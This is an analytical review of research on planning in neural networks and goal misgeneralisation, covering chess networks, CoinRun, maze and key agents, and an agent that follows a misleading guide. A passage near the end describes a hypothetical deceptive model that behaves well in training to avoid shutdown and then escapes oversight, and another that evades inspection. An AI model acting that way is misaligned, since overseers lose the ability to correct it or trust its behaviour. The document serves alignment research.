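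The 92% figure applies only to carefully selected positions. The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles, each with a single winning move. They dropped any in which the weak network gave more than 10% probability to one of the winning side's moves, and any in which Leela gave less than 50%. They also required the opponent's reply to be easy to predict, which left about 22,500 puzzles. In 83% of these, the reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. Most of the effects were weaker in the other 17%. The selection makes sense for testing whether look-ahead exists, but we can't infer from it how often Leela uses look-ahead in an ordinary game.

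### Longer lines and overruled solutions

Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play, but means-end reasoning also involves comparing alternatives, as the robot would have to do with the wall and the open route. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for this kind of comparison in the same network. He used 609 puzzles with two good first moves, to which the network gave roughly equal probability. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other, as one would expect if it compares the two lines by where they lead.

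Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves (the seventh is the player's fourth). The probe was less accurate for later moves, and its accuracy for the seventh was low, though still higher than with a random network. The results depended heavily on the type of puzzle. The layer-12 head mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player's next move was to a different square, especially if checkmate followed. The head seemed to respond to this pattern both at the start of a sequence and later in it, which suggests a reusable mechanism. But Cruz couldn't say whether this was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

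A network that looks ahead may not play the move it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which stopping at an intermediate layer gave the right move but the final output was wrong. Patching, blocking links and probing on these puzzles all gave results similar to those for solved puzzles, so the look-ahead was working.

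In 87% of these puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. The researchers suspected a learned preference for safety. When they adjusted the activations to make the network less responsive to the opponent's threats, it solved 72% of the puzzles it had failed. They also ran the search that produces Leela's training targets. The search put an average of 93% of its visits on the right move, so the demonstrator would have made the sacrifice.

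This complicates the wall-breaking argument, which assumes that a robot with an internal planner will do what the planner recommends. In Leela, habits that work well in most games sometimes override look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues think the positions where this happens most likely never came up in training, so the network seems to play more cautiously in unfamiliar situations than the planner it copies. David Krueger worried that a copy would plan without its demonstrator's limits. Leela is a poor test of that because its demonstrator searches far more thoroughly than the network can. A copy of a person would have more room to plan further than its demonstrator.

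### Planning learned from reward and from text

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get a box permanently stuck. The agent learned from reward, with no demonstrator and no built-in model of what its moves would do. Unlike the version of Leela in the chess studies, its network has a memory that lasts from one step to the next.

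The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes changed as the network computed. In one example, the network began with a direct route that wouldn't work and replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before acting, its plans predicted its later actions more accurately.

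The researchers then tried to change the agent's plans. In levels with a short path and a long one, they altered the activations to represent the squares on the short path as ones the agent would never step on, and the start of the long path as the way to go. The agent took the long path and solved the level in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% when the researchers used random patterns instead. The same method redirected boxes less reliably, succeeding in 56% to 81% of attempts.

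This is stronger evidence of planning than we have for Leela, since changing the agent's internal plan changed its behaviour over a whole level. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is mainly examples, but in some, which are close to Steiner's case, it plans in levels where walls appear or disappear. These results can't support Steiner's claim about imitation, because this agent was trained from the start with reward for reaching an outcome. They do mean that we can infer little about which kind of training produced a planner from finding one inside a network.

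Language models are closer to Steiner's robot, because they are first trained to predict what people wrote, and people who write verse often have the rhyme in mind before they write the line. Anthropic reported in 2025 that one of its Claude models similarly activated possible words to end a line before starting to write it. When the researchers suppressed one of these words, the model wrote a line that led to a different rhyme. The model had received further training after learning to predict text, so the finding doesn't show that prediction alone produced the planning.

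### Copies that outplay their demonstrators

If a network plays better than everyone in its training data, that might suggest it has learned to pursue winning instead of imitating people. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the next move in Lichess games between people rated below a set maximum. The networks with maximums of 1,000 and 1,300 both reached ratings of about 1,500. A third, with a maximum of 1,500, didn't surpass the players it was trained on.

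The networks outplayed their demonstrators only at low temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely output. In the usual form, a temperature of τ replaces each probability p with one proportional to p^(1/τ). At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and near zero the model almost always produces its most likely output.

Suppose players in some position find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise choose evenly among six bad moves, 10% each. A perfect imitator also plays the best move 40% of the time. Lowering its sampling temperature to 0.5 raises this to 73%, and near zero it reaches 100%, because the players' mistakes are spread out and the best move is their most common choice. If they had all made the same tempting mistake instead, they would have played it 60% of the time, and an imitator with a temperature near zero would play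 it every time.

Zhang and colleagues prove that low temperature is necessary in a simplified setting where all the demonstrators face the same situations. An exact imitator of k demonstrators, f₁ to f_k, averages their probabilities. Its expected reward R is then the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best of them:

$$R(\bar f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\le \max_i R(f_i)$$

Most of the gain came from a few positions. Near-zero temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players lose mostly through occasional blunders. The researchers think the third network failed because its data were less varied. A player rated 1,000 may play like a 1,500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1,500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2,000-rated one in this way.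 The data became less varied as the rating limit rose, although the researchers could measure this only in common positions, mainly from openings and endgames.

These networks played better than the players whose games they were trained on, but their rating of 1,500 is ordinary for a human. Each move they chose was also one they predicted a weak player would be likely to make, but no weak player would play a whole game with so few blunders. Zhang and colleagues claim only that the method removes errors, and say it gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert.

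Voting can even make an imitator worse. At the fork in the obstacle course, most people went left, although going right worked better. A plain imitator finishes in good time in 18% of attempts, as often as the people did. At near-zero temperature, it always goes left, because voting favours the most common choice whether or not it works, and its success rate falls to 10%. For the same reason, a robot at low temperature would be less likely to break a wall that its model predicts most people would walk around.

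Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish removing errors from two other ways a model can surpass the sources it imitates. They created artificial experts who wrote about fictional people and places and got some of the facts wrong. When 100 experts each knew a random 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes, a language model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly. A model can also learn which expert to follow on each subject, as long as experts write more about what they know. Such a model may do well even if the experts share misconceptions outside their own fields.

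The remaining way is to combine knowledge from different experts. If one expert knows who founded a company and another knows where that person was born, a model trained on both might say where the company's founder was born. This would go beyond removing noise, because none of the demonstrators could have given the answer. Combining knowledge is also closer to the robot's situation, where nobody in the data has faced a breakable wall and the model has to put together things it learned separately. The chess result isn't evidence that a model can do this.

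Imitators can also reproduce their demonstrators' limits. Monroe and colleagues trained Maia-3 on human games and gave it both players' ratings. It correctly predicted 57.1% of the moves in new games, beating earlier systems across a wide range of skill levels. To predict weak players' moves more accurately, a model has to get better at predicting their mistakes. This supports Cohen and Hutter's view that a capable imitator can distinguish human plans from ideal ones, at least where the data contain plenty of human mistakes.

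### When the aim of the game changes

If a chess network had a goal of its own, one might expect to see it when the rules change. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network to copy the best moves of Stockfish, a leading chess program, and then had it play Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king. Black therefore can't checkmate and has to capture every white piece to win.

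The network made legal moves 96% of the time but finished last in a tournament against five weakened versions of a program built for chess variants. As Black it won 76 of 250 games, partly by capturing pieces. Capturing pieces is usually good in ordinary chess too, and the researchers never told the network that the aim had changed, so a habit of capturing would explain the wins as well as pursuit of a new aim would. The network's weak play is mostly a capability failure and doesn't reveal a hidden goal that it kept pursuing under the new rules.

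The network also receives only the current position, so it can't detect that the same position has occurred twice before, and it easily lets opponents force a draw by repetition. The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied also receives one board at a time. It may represent a checkmate two of its own turns ahead, but it carries nothing over to the next turn and has to compute the line again. This can look like steady pursuit of checkmate because each new calculation tends to continue the same line.

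Whether such calculations count as a goal depends on the definition, but they are narrower than wanting something in the world. Leela looks a few moves ahead on a chessboard and outputs only the next move. A robot that chose its movements this way could still break a wall, but it wouldn't need to care about finishing after someone switched it to another task.

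## The game agent that ignored the coin

The chess networks copied a planner and showed signs of looking ahead, but none of them clearly went on pursuing the wrong result when conditions changed. The best-known example of a system that did comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. Its agent learned only from reward, with no demonstrator to copy, so the example isn't direct evidence about imitation. But by changing only the coin's position, researchers could see what the agent had learned to do.

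### A coin that never moved

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and runs and jumps past enemies, saws and pits to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 randomly generated levels so that it couldn't succeed by memorising a few routes. The agent chose its moves based on the picture on the screen. It earned a reward of 10 for touching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin sat at the far right, next to a wall, and touching it ended the level.

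The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, often straight past the coin. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from the capability failure that occurs when they change the image's contrast and the agent can no longer make sense of the screen.

The engineers' reward was correct throughout, and they never rewarded the agent for reaching the end of a level. The agent scored badly on the same reward that had trained it, whereas in many other AI failures the reward is faulty and the system scores highly by doing something nobody wanted.

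### Counting the missed coins

An agent that ignores coins will still run into many of them on its way to the wall, so the raw success rate can be misleading. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a program that picked at random between running right, jumping right and stepping down to the right got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from survival, since a character that dies early passes fewer coins. The researchers also recorded the trained agent jumping against the end wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it.

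A fairer comparison is to run the same trained agent with the coin hidden. Shah and colleagues did this in a replication that used a different training algorithm and a network with memory. Their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that it mostly got coins by accident. In a similar comparison, Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than an agent that treated the coin as invisible would have, so the coin may have had some influence on their agent.

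When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agent missed it far less often. jbkjr and Langosco had already published the same result online in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (2021), where a reader put the drop at about threefold. The reader also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often when more of their training levels had randomly placed coins.

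Shah and colleagues tried a milder change, placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training. The agent then went for coins anywhere in the level. It had never seen a coin near the start, but the coin was no longer always at the very end during training.

### Mazes and keys

Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of failure in three other games. In the first, a mouse had to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze during training. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. A little variety in training helped less than in CoinRun. Agents trained with the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner still relied on its location unless the region was quite large.

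In the second game, position gave no such cue. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, and the researchers then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. Nothing in training had determined whether colour or shape mattered, so choosing the gem was a failure only if the engineers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things.

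In the third game, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests. Each chest used up one key, and only chests earned a reward. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so finding keys was the hard part and nearly every key was worth having. The researchers then reversed the ratio. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were now useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. The agent had learned to pursue keys, which had been useful in training only for opening chests.

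### What the network responded to

Like Leela, the CoinRun agent has a policy output and a value output, which here predicts future reward. Training uses the value estimate to evaluate the policy's moves, but the agent doesn't use it during play. Langosco and colleagues compared the value estimates for 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin in view. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference.

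They then made the end wall permeable. The value estimate peaked just before the wall, so an agent that followed it would have stopped there. This agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. The policy seems to have learned "move right", while the value output seems to have learned something closer to "reach the wall". Steiner's robot broke a wall because that was the quickest way to the finish, but this agent showed no sign of comparing routes.

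*Understanding RL Vision* (2020) had already examined the internals of a CoinRun network that failed only about one level in 200. By tracing which parts of the image affected the network's value estimate, meaning its estimated chance of success, it identified internal features that respond to particular objects, including coins. At one point a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, raised the estimate from 95% to 98%, apparently because the network mistook the shape for a coin.

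The researchers tested some of these features by editing the network. When they removed its response to saws, the share of levels the agent lost to saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, and its other failures barely changed. This is good evidence that the network used that feature to avoid saws. The researchers report no similar edit for coins, so the evidence that the coin feature guided the agent's movements is weaker.

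jbkjr and Langosco put the same published network into levels with the coin moved, and it also ran past. With the inspection tools, they found that a moved coin generally no longer raised the value estimate. Several features still responded to coins, but mostly in combination with something else, such as a saw or coloured ground. It seems that the network could detect a coin without heading for it, and that its detection depended on the surroundings.

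Jacob Hilton, who had worked on the earlier inspection, agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level. But he pointed out that the network had been trained on a slightly different version of the game, so more had changed than the coin's position. The method for choosing which features to examine might also have missed a coin feature whose effect was weaker but not absent. And if the coin did matter less, the tests couldn't show whether the network was detecting it less strongly or making less use of what it detected.

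### Two objectives with the same best moves

Langosco and colleagues call the reward that the engineers trained on the intended objective, R. The behavioural objective, R′, is a different reward that the agent appears to be maximising. In their definition, goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent earns little of R in a new environment because it still acts capably but seems to pursue R′. The full version adds a statistical test of whether the behaviour is goal-directed. Armstrong and colleagues write the central idea as

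$$\pi\approx\pi^{R}\approx\pi^{R'}\ \text{on } E,\qquad \pi\approx\pi^{R'}\not\approx\pi^{R}\ \text{on } E'$$

Here π is the agent's policy, π with a reward as its superscript is a policy that maximises that reward, E is the set of training environments and E′ is the set of new ones. In CoinRun, R is the reward for touching the coin and R′ is the reward for reaching the right-hand end. The same moves maximise both rewards as long as the coin stays at the end.

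*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* generalizes this. It calls a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if they have exactly the same optimal policies in every training situation. It also assumes that the training method may output any agent that acts optimally for the training objective in every training situation. If the environment is ambiguous and the second objective leads to very different behaviour outside training, the method may output an agent that follows the second objective there.

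One agent could go for the coin in every level, while another could go for it in training levels and for the right-hand end in all others. Both would play the training levels perfectly, so a method that measures only performance on those levels can't rule out the second.

The result shows what may happen, but it doesn't measure how often. Real training methods have inductive biases, which favour some agents over others that perform equally well. In CoinRun these biases seem to have favoured running right, perhaps because it is a simple rule for choosing moves. A different network or training method might have favoured the coin. The result also requires the two objectives to match exactly in training, which isn't quite true of the keys and chests, because an agent that collects keys greedily does well when keys are scarce, but not perfectly.

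*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* covers cases where the match is close but not exact. Suppose the best possible score on any level is 1 and the worst is 0, and that training stops once the agent's average is within 0.02 of the best achievable. If the coin is out of place in 1% of training levels, an agent that always ignores it loses at most 0.01 on average by doing so. Training may therefore stop with this agent, even if it fails on every level where the coin is out of place.

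### Making rare levels count

One remedy is to judge an agent by its worst level instead of its average. The regret of a policy π on a level θ is the gap between the best achievable score and the policy's own:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

where V is the expected score. An agent that misses every moved coin has a regret close to 1 on those levels, however rare they are. If training could bring the worst regret down to 0.02, the agent would be within 0.02 of the best score on every level, and so in any mixture of levels it met later. The paper proves this for an idealised method that can always find the worst levels.

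The researchers compared practical regret-based methods with ordinary training on randomly chosen levels. They used three small maze games, based on those of Langosco and colleagues, and varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and its substitute required different behaviour. In the game where the cheese was usually in the corner, ordinary training needed such levels to make up about 10% of the total to learn the right goal, while all the regret-based methods learned it with 1%. Ordinary training also needed about 10% in the game with keys and chests, but only 1% in the game where the cheese usually sat on a dish.

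The strongest method stored levels on which the agent had high regret and made small edits to them to produce similar ones. Agents trained this way learned the intended goals at every share the researchers tried above zero, down to one level in 100,000. But the method relied on a program that calculated the best possible score on each level, which engineers would rarely have for a realistic task. When it used the agent's own best score so far instead, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. The agent seldom did well by chance on levels with few chests, so the method underestimated how much the agent could improve there.

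These methods also need a way to find the revealing levels. If training included none, the method prevented the failure only when its edits could create them. The engineers' reward also has to be right in those levels. Engineers can easily say what the reward should be when the cheese moves in a maze, but in a real task they may be least sure what they want in unusual situations.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to train an agent without reward in the new levels. The agent explored 50 levels with the coin moved, and an algorithm compared the images with those from training. The algorithm produced two guesses about what had earned the reward, which roughly matched "reach the end" and "get the coin". An agent trained to satisfy both got the coin in 65.42% of levels. When a person picked the right guess from two sample images, the figure rose to 71.70%. The algorithm is proprietary and the test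 covers only one game, but the result suggests that asking a single well-chosen question can be valuable once a system has identified what is uncertain.

### Doubts about the goal and the harm

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* objects that these experiments show only behaviour. The agent ran to the right, but that doesn't prove it had learned a goal. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher interviewed for the review, suggested that such systems might just be following the wrong heuristic. This is hard to rule out for CoinRun, since "move right unless something is in the way" would explain most of what the agent did. The review concedes that the distinction may not matter much in practice, because a sufficiently capable system that acts as if it had the wrong goal is a problem whether or not it has one.

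Researchers can sometimes learn more by changing the network. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes earlier work by Mini and colleagues on a maze-solving agent. They found "cheese channels", parts of the network that they could selectively switch off to change where the agent went. This is stronger evidence than behaviour alone that something inside the agent represented a target, but it doesn't show that the agent planned a route there or compared possible outcomes.

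The review's other doubt is that learning a wrong goal often makes a system incompetent. Its clearest example is a system that learned to associate malignant skin lesions with the rulers that doctors place beside them in photographs. On more varied pictures, the system is bad at detecting cancer. CoinRun separates a wrong goal from incompetence unusually cleanly because the same running and jumping serve both objectives, so the agent can look just as skilled after the coin has moved.

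The harm in CoinRun is also slight. The definition of goal misgeneralisation requires low reward but sets no threshold. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that falling short of the best outcome needn't do any damage, and compare the result of deploying an agent with the result of not deploying it. An agent that misses the coin scores zero, the same as if nobody had played, so it is useless on that level but leaves nobody worse off.

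This might change with more capable systems, given the point from Ngo and colleagues that better predictions help a planning agent reach a wrong result. Such an agent looks for the sequence of actions that solves

$$\max_{a_1,\dots,a_H}\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\hat r(s_t)\right]$$

where p̂ is its model of the world, r̂ is its scoring rule and H is how many steps it plans ahead. Suppose the end of the level held something fragile that was worth 100 to the engineers, and the agent always broke it on arrival. A clumsy agent that got there in 40% of attempts would cost them 40 on average, while one that predicted its jumps well enough to get there in 95% would cost them 95.

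There is no evidence that the CoinRun agent plans in this way, and its extra skill did no damage. It probably ran into more coins because it survived longer. Greater skill makes a wrong goal worse only when pursuing that goal harms something people care about.

### From rewards to demonstrations

The same ambiguity would arise if the agent were trained by imitation instead of reward. Suppose engineers had recorded a skilled player on the same training levels and used behavioural cloning to train a network to copy the player's moves. A player who wanted the coin and one who wanted to reach the end would make the same moves, so the recordings wouldn't show which goal the player had. The network might also run past a moved coin, although small copying errors could make it fall into a pit first.

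Shah and colleagues give a small example of a system that does learn from someone's choices. An assistant observes how a customer called Alice books flights and fits weights on cost, stops and night travel to explain her choices. Alice's real weights are −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for a stop and −3 for flying at night. The assistant happens to learn 1, −5 and 2. The table gives the scores for one set of flights in its training data.

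| Flight | Alice's weights | Assistant's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cost 7, non-stop, night (Alice's choice) | −10 | 9 |
| Cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |

Both sets of weights rank Alice's choice first, because she cares most about avoiding a stop and only one flight is non-stop. If the next choice is between a non-stop day flight at a cost of 4 and a non-stop night flight at 8, Alice's weights give −4 and −11, so she would take the day flight. The assistant's weights give 4 and 10, so it books the night flight. Its weights fit every choice it saw, but it still learned to prefer expensive night flights. This is closer to inverse reinforcement learning than to behavioural cloning.

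Demonstrations have one advantage over reward when the coin has been moved. An agent trained by reward earns nothing when it runs past the coin, but it can't learn from this where it should have gone. It has to reach the coin by chance before training can strengthen that behaviour. A recording of a player turning back for the coin shows the right moves. Rare recordings may also affect training more than rare rewards, because the logarithmic score used in behavioural cloning sets no limit on the penalty for a confident wrong prediction.

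An imitator has no reward from which to calculate regret, so methods that search for high-regret levels can't be applied to it directly. Engineers could instead look for levels where different explanations of the player's behavior predict different moves, and ask the player to play those.

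## The agent that kept following a bad guide

Unlike CoinRun, the main experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* gave the agent a demonstrator to copy. Shah and colleagues took an agent that had learned to follow an expert partner through a game and paired it with a partner that always went the wrong way. The agent followed this partner too and kept incurring penalties, even though they had never rewarded it for following anyone.

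Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues at Google DeepMind built the agent that Shah and colleagues discuss. They designed it to learn new tasks by watching someone else do them, and described it in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) and *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023).

### A game with a hidden order

The agent moves around a simulated 3D landscape with bumpy ground, obstacles and several large coloured spheres. It has to visit the spheres in a repeating order, which the program picks at random for each game and doesn't reveal. The first sphere always earns a point. After that, a correct sphere earns a point, a wrong one costs a point, and going straight back to the previous sphere earns nothing. The order counts in either direction, and after a mistake the player can start again in either direction from wherever it is.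 With n spheres, the chance of guessing a correct order is

$$\frac{2}{(n-1)!}$$

which is one in 12 for five spheres.

In training, the agent often had a partner, a simple program that always visited the spheres in the correct order. The partner disappeared and reappeared at random, so remembering the route helped the agent score. The agent's points came only from its own visits, not from staying close to the partner. The researchers also trained the network to predict where the partner was, which made it keep track of the partner. An agent trained without any partner learned to avoid the spheres altogether.

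The agent senses its surroundings through simulated laser beams, which detect the type and distance of whatever they hit, and the colour of any sphere. Its network also receives the agent's past reward as an input, so it gets a signal when the agent loses a point at a sphere. The network has a memory that lasts through the game.

### Penalty after penalty

Shah and colleagues tested the agent with several kinds of partner, running 100 games with each, in worlds with obstacles and five spheres. They report that with the expert, the agent did about as well as the expert itself. For comparison, Bhoopchand and colleagues found that the expert averaged 23.5 points in a five-sphere game on flat, empty ground. With the bad guide, which Shah and colleagues call the anti-expert, the agent scored well below zero. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

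Suppose we number the spheres 1 to 5 in the correct order. To lose a point on every move between spheres, a guide has to trace a star: 1, 3, 5, 2, 4 and back to 1. An agent that follows it through 24 visits gains one point on the first visit and loses one on each of the other 23, finishing on −22.

The agent's inputs contained enough information for it to do much better. Each move shows whether two spheres are neighbours in the correct order, and only 12 orders are possible if we ignore direction. A player that kept track of its results could work out the order after at most three penalties. It could also learn from the bad guide, because the correct order is made up of exactly the links that the star leaves out.

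The agent followed the guide skilfully round the obstacles from one wrong sphere to the next. But when Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is a capability failure.

Bhoopchand and colleagues, who built the agent, had already seen it follow bad guidance. In one example, the partner led correctly for half the game and then went wrong, and the agent kept following. In another, the partner showed a wrong route and then disappeared, and the agent kept repeating the route alone. It had therefore stored the route and was not just chasing a moving figure.

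### Copying a route or sharing an aim

Unlike a network trained by behavioural cloning, this agent learned from reward, but the strategy it learned was to copy the expert. Its engineers rewarded a result and it seemed bent on copying, whereas Steiner's imagined robot learned to copy people and then seemed bent on reaching a finish line. The expert never went wrong during training, so training couldn't separate copying the expert from pursuing the rewarded result.

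There is good evidence that the agent was copying. Every game has two equally good solutions, one in each direction. Bhoopchand and colleagues had the expert demonstrate one or the other in 1,000 trials, and every correct lap the agent completed was in the expert's direction.

Copying a partner could mean repeating their actions or adopting their goal. When the partner is an expert, both rules lead to the same behavior, and so does a third rule, collecting points.

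| Rule | Expert | Guide that aims for the correct order but slips | Guide that aims for the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the partner's visits | Correct order | Repeats the slip | Wrong order |
| Pursue the partner's aim | Correct order | Corrects the slip | Wrong order |
| Collect points | Correct order | Corrects the slip after a penalty | Tries other orders after a few penalties |

The experiment rules out the last rule, at least as a description of what the agent did. It doesn't distinguish between the first two if we treat the wrong order as the bad guide's aim. But it counts against a more sophisticated version of the second rule, in which the agent assumes that every partner wants points. Such an agent would take the penalties as a sign that its partner was mistaken, and would stop following that partner.

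A clumsy guide would be more informative. When the builders added random noise to the expert's movements, the agent could still identify and remember the correct route with up to 30% noise. With 50%, it could succeed by following the expert while the expert was present. The agent evidently doesn't need to copy every movement, but it could succeed by registering which spheres the expert enters, without representing why.

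Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest another test, in which the spheres move when the partner leaves but the order of colours stays the same. An agent that had memorised a path would go to the old positions, while one that had memorised the order would go to the new ones. Even going to the new positions wouldn't show that the agent had worked out the partner's goal.

A learner can also cope with new goals without inferring anyone's aims. *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026) describes simulated learners that watch an expert search for rewards. Some become more likely to choose the expert's actions, and others learn to expect more reward from those actions, but none tries to work out the expert's goals. They still generalise well when tested later without the expert and with the rewards rearranged, especially if they have their own model of the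 environment.

### Could the agent have done the task?

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by what a system does and what it could easily be made to do. A system's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does well at that goal in a given setting without further tuning. The same behaviour can be consistent with several goals. A system is capable of a task if engineers can quickly tune it to do the task well, compared with training a new system from scratch. Tuning might mean a little extra training or, for a language model, a different prompt.

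Goal misgeneralisation then occurs in a new setting if the system has the capabilities the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not the intended one. The capability condition is an addition to the definition by Langosco and colleagues. It excludes systems that do the wrong thing because they can't do the right one.

With the bad guide, the agent's behaviour clearly fits "follow the partner" and not "visit the spheres in the correct order". It is less clear that the agent meets the capability condition. Shah and colleagues list its capabilities as getting around the environment and imitating another agent. To succeed with a bad guide, the agent would also have to work out the order by trial and error, and Bhoopchand and colleagues found that it couldn't solve the task alone.

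The agent's training may explain why it kept following a bad guide. In a small, empty world with four spheres, a similar agent first explored, then learned to follow the expert and later to remember the route. With more training, it learned to test possible orders for visiting the spheres by itself and eventually outscored the expert. For the final agent, the researchers made the worlds harder whenever copying was going well. This kept the agent dependent on its partner, and it never learned to experiment by itself.

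The agent may still meet Shah and colleagues' capability condition despite failing without a good guide, because the definition allows for some tuning. The small-world agent is encouraging because it learned to experiment after learning to copy, whereas an agent trained without an expert scored nothing. A direct test would train the finished agent further, with bad guides or none, and compare its progress with a new agent's. Shah and colleagues don't report such a test. If the finished agent needed about as much training as the new one, it would fail the condition, however skilfully it followed a guide.

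But a lack of skill can't fully explain the penalties. The agent could have avoided nearly all of them by staying out of the spheres, as the agent trained without a partner did.

### Trees and needless questions

The capability condition is also hard to apply to another of Shah and colleagues' examples, in which an agent on a small grid earns a point for each tree it cuts down. It never stops learning, so there is no separate test phase. If n trees are standing, the chance that a new one appears at each step is

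$$\max\left(10^{-6},\ 0.3\times\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right)$$

This is about 26% with seven trees, 9% with one, and one in a million with none.

At first the agent is so bad at cutting trees that getting faster always increases its reward. Its experience therefore fits both "cut sustainably" and "cut as fast as possible". As it improves, it usually destroys the whole forest and gets almost no reward for a long time before it learns to leave enough trees standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth to zero, the agent never recovered. Continual learning can correct a mistake only if the agent can still learn after making it. But the agent may not have learned to hold back yet, in which case this was a failure of capability.

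Shah and colleagues' language-model example fits the condition better. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, a prompt containing ten worked examples of simple algebra. Each had exactly two unknowns, and the computer requested both values before giving the answer. Gopher handled new problems with one or three unknowns appropriately, but when there were none, its first reply was still a question. Given 6 + 2, it replied with a question about the value of 6. After the user entered "6", Gopher answered 8, so it could clearly do the sum.

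The Gopher example is closer to ordinary imitation than the sphere game is, because Gopher was trained to predict text and was continuing a pattern of examples. Shah and colleagues describe its goal as asking at least one question before answering. One could also say that Gopher copied the format of the examples too faithfully.

### Two models that train alike

Shah and colleagues use these cases to introduce a more worrying possibility, imagining two very knowledgeable AI systems. The intended model does the task as its designers meant. The deceptive model has some other goal, but it knows that people may shut it down if it behaves badly, so it does the task well during training. Both get the same scores, even if the scoring is perfect, and training could produce either. Later, the deceptive model might try to escape human oversight to pursue its own goal.

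The sphere agent is far from being a deceptive model. There is no sign that it represents what its designers wanted, and a single game with a bad guide exposes the problem, whereas a deceptive model would pass any test that it recognised as one. As in CoinRun, the comparison shows what training could produce but not how likely that is.

The two problems also need different remedies. A deceptive model must in some sense represent that its designers would object to its plans, so researchers might find that knowledge by examining the network. Shah and colleagues warn that selecting models this way could produce one that evades the inspection too. For the sphere agent, Bhoopchand and colleagues propose training with a wider range of partners, including clumsy ones and ones with different aims, so it learns when to copy.

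Varied training did help in another of Shah and colleagues' games, where apples earned points and shields only protected against monsters. An agent trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting too many shields after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step games switched to collecting apples.

### A habit of following or a goal of following

*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), a shorter account of the work, gives the agent's goal as "follow the red agent". But perhaps the sight of a partner just triggers a routine that used to earn a reward. Psychologists have a standard test for telling goals from habits in animals, called outcome devaluation. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food less desirable, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill. Then they check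 whether it keeps pressing when no food arrives. The rat should stop if it was pressing to get the food, and continue if it was pressing out of habit. According to *Predictive representations* (2024), rats tend to press less after moderate training but carry on after extensive training.

The bad guide is a rough version of this test, since following used to earn points and now loses them. The agent kept following, which suggests that it wasn't doing so for the points. But devaluing the points can't show whether following was a habit or had become a goal in itself, because the agent would have kept following either way.

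Researchers could separate these possibilities by changing what the agent has to do to follow. Suppose the partner goes behind a long wall, and the agent can rejoin it only by first moving away and losing sight of it. An agent that routinely heads towards the partner would end up pressed against the wall, while one that chooses movements because they help it reach the partner should take the detour at the first attempt. The detour would have to be unlike anything in training, because the agent had already learned there to get round ordinary obstacles.

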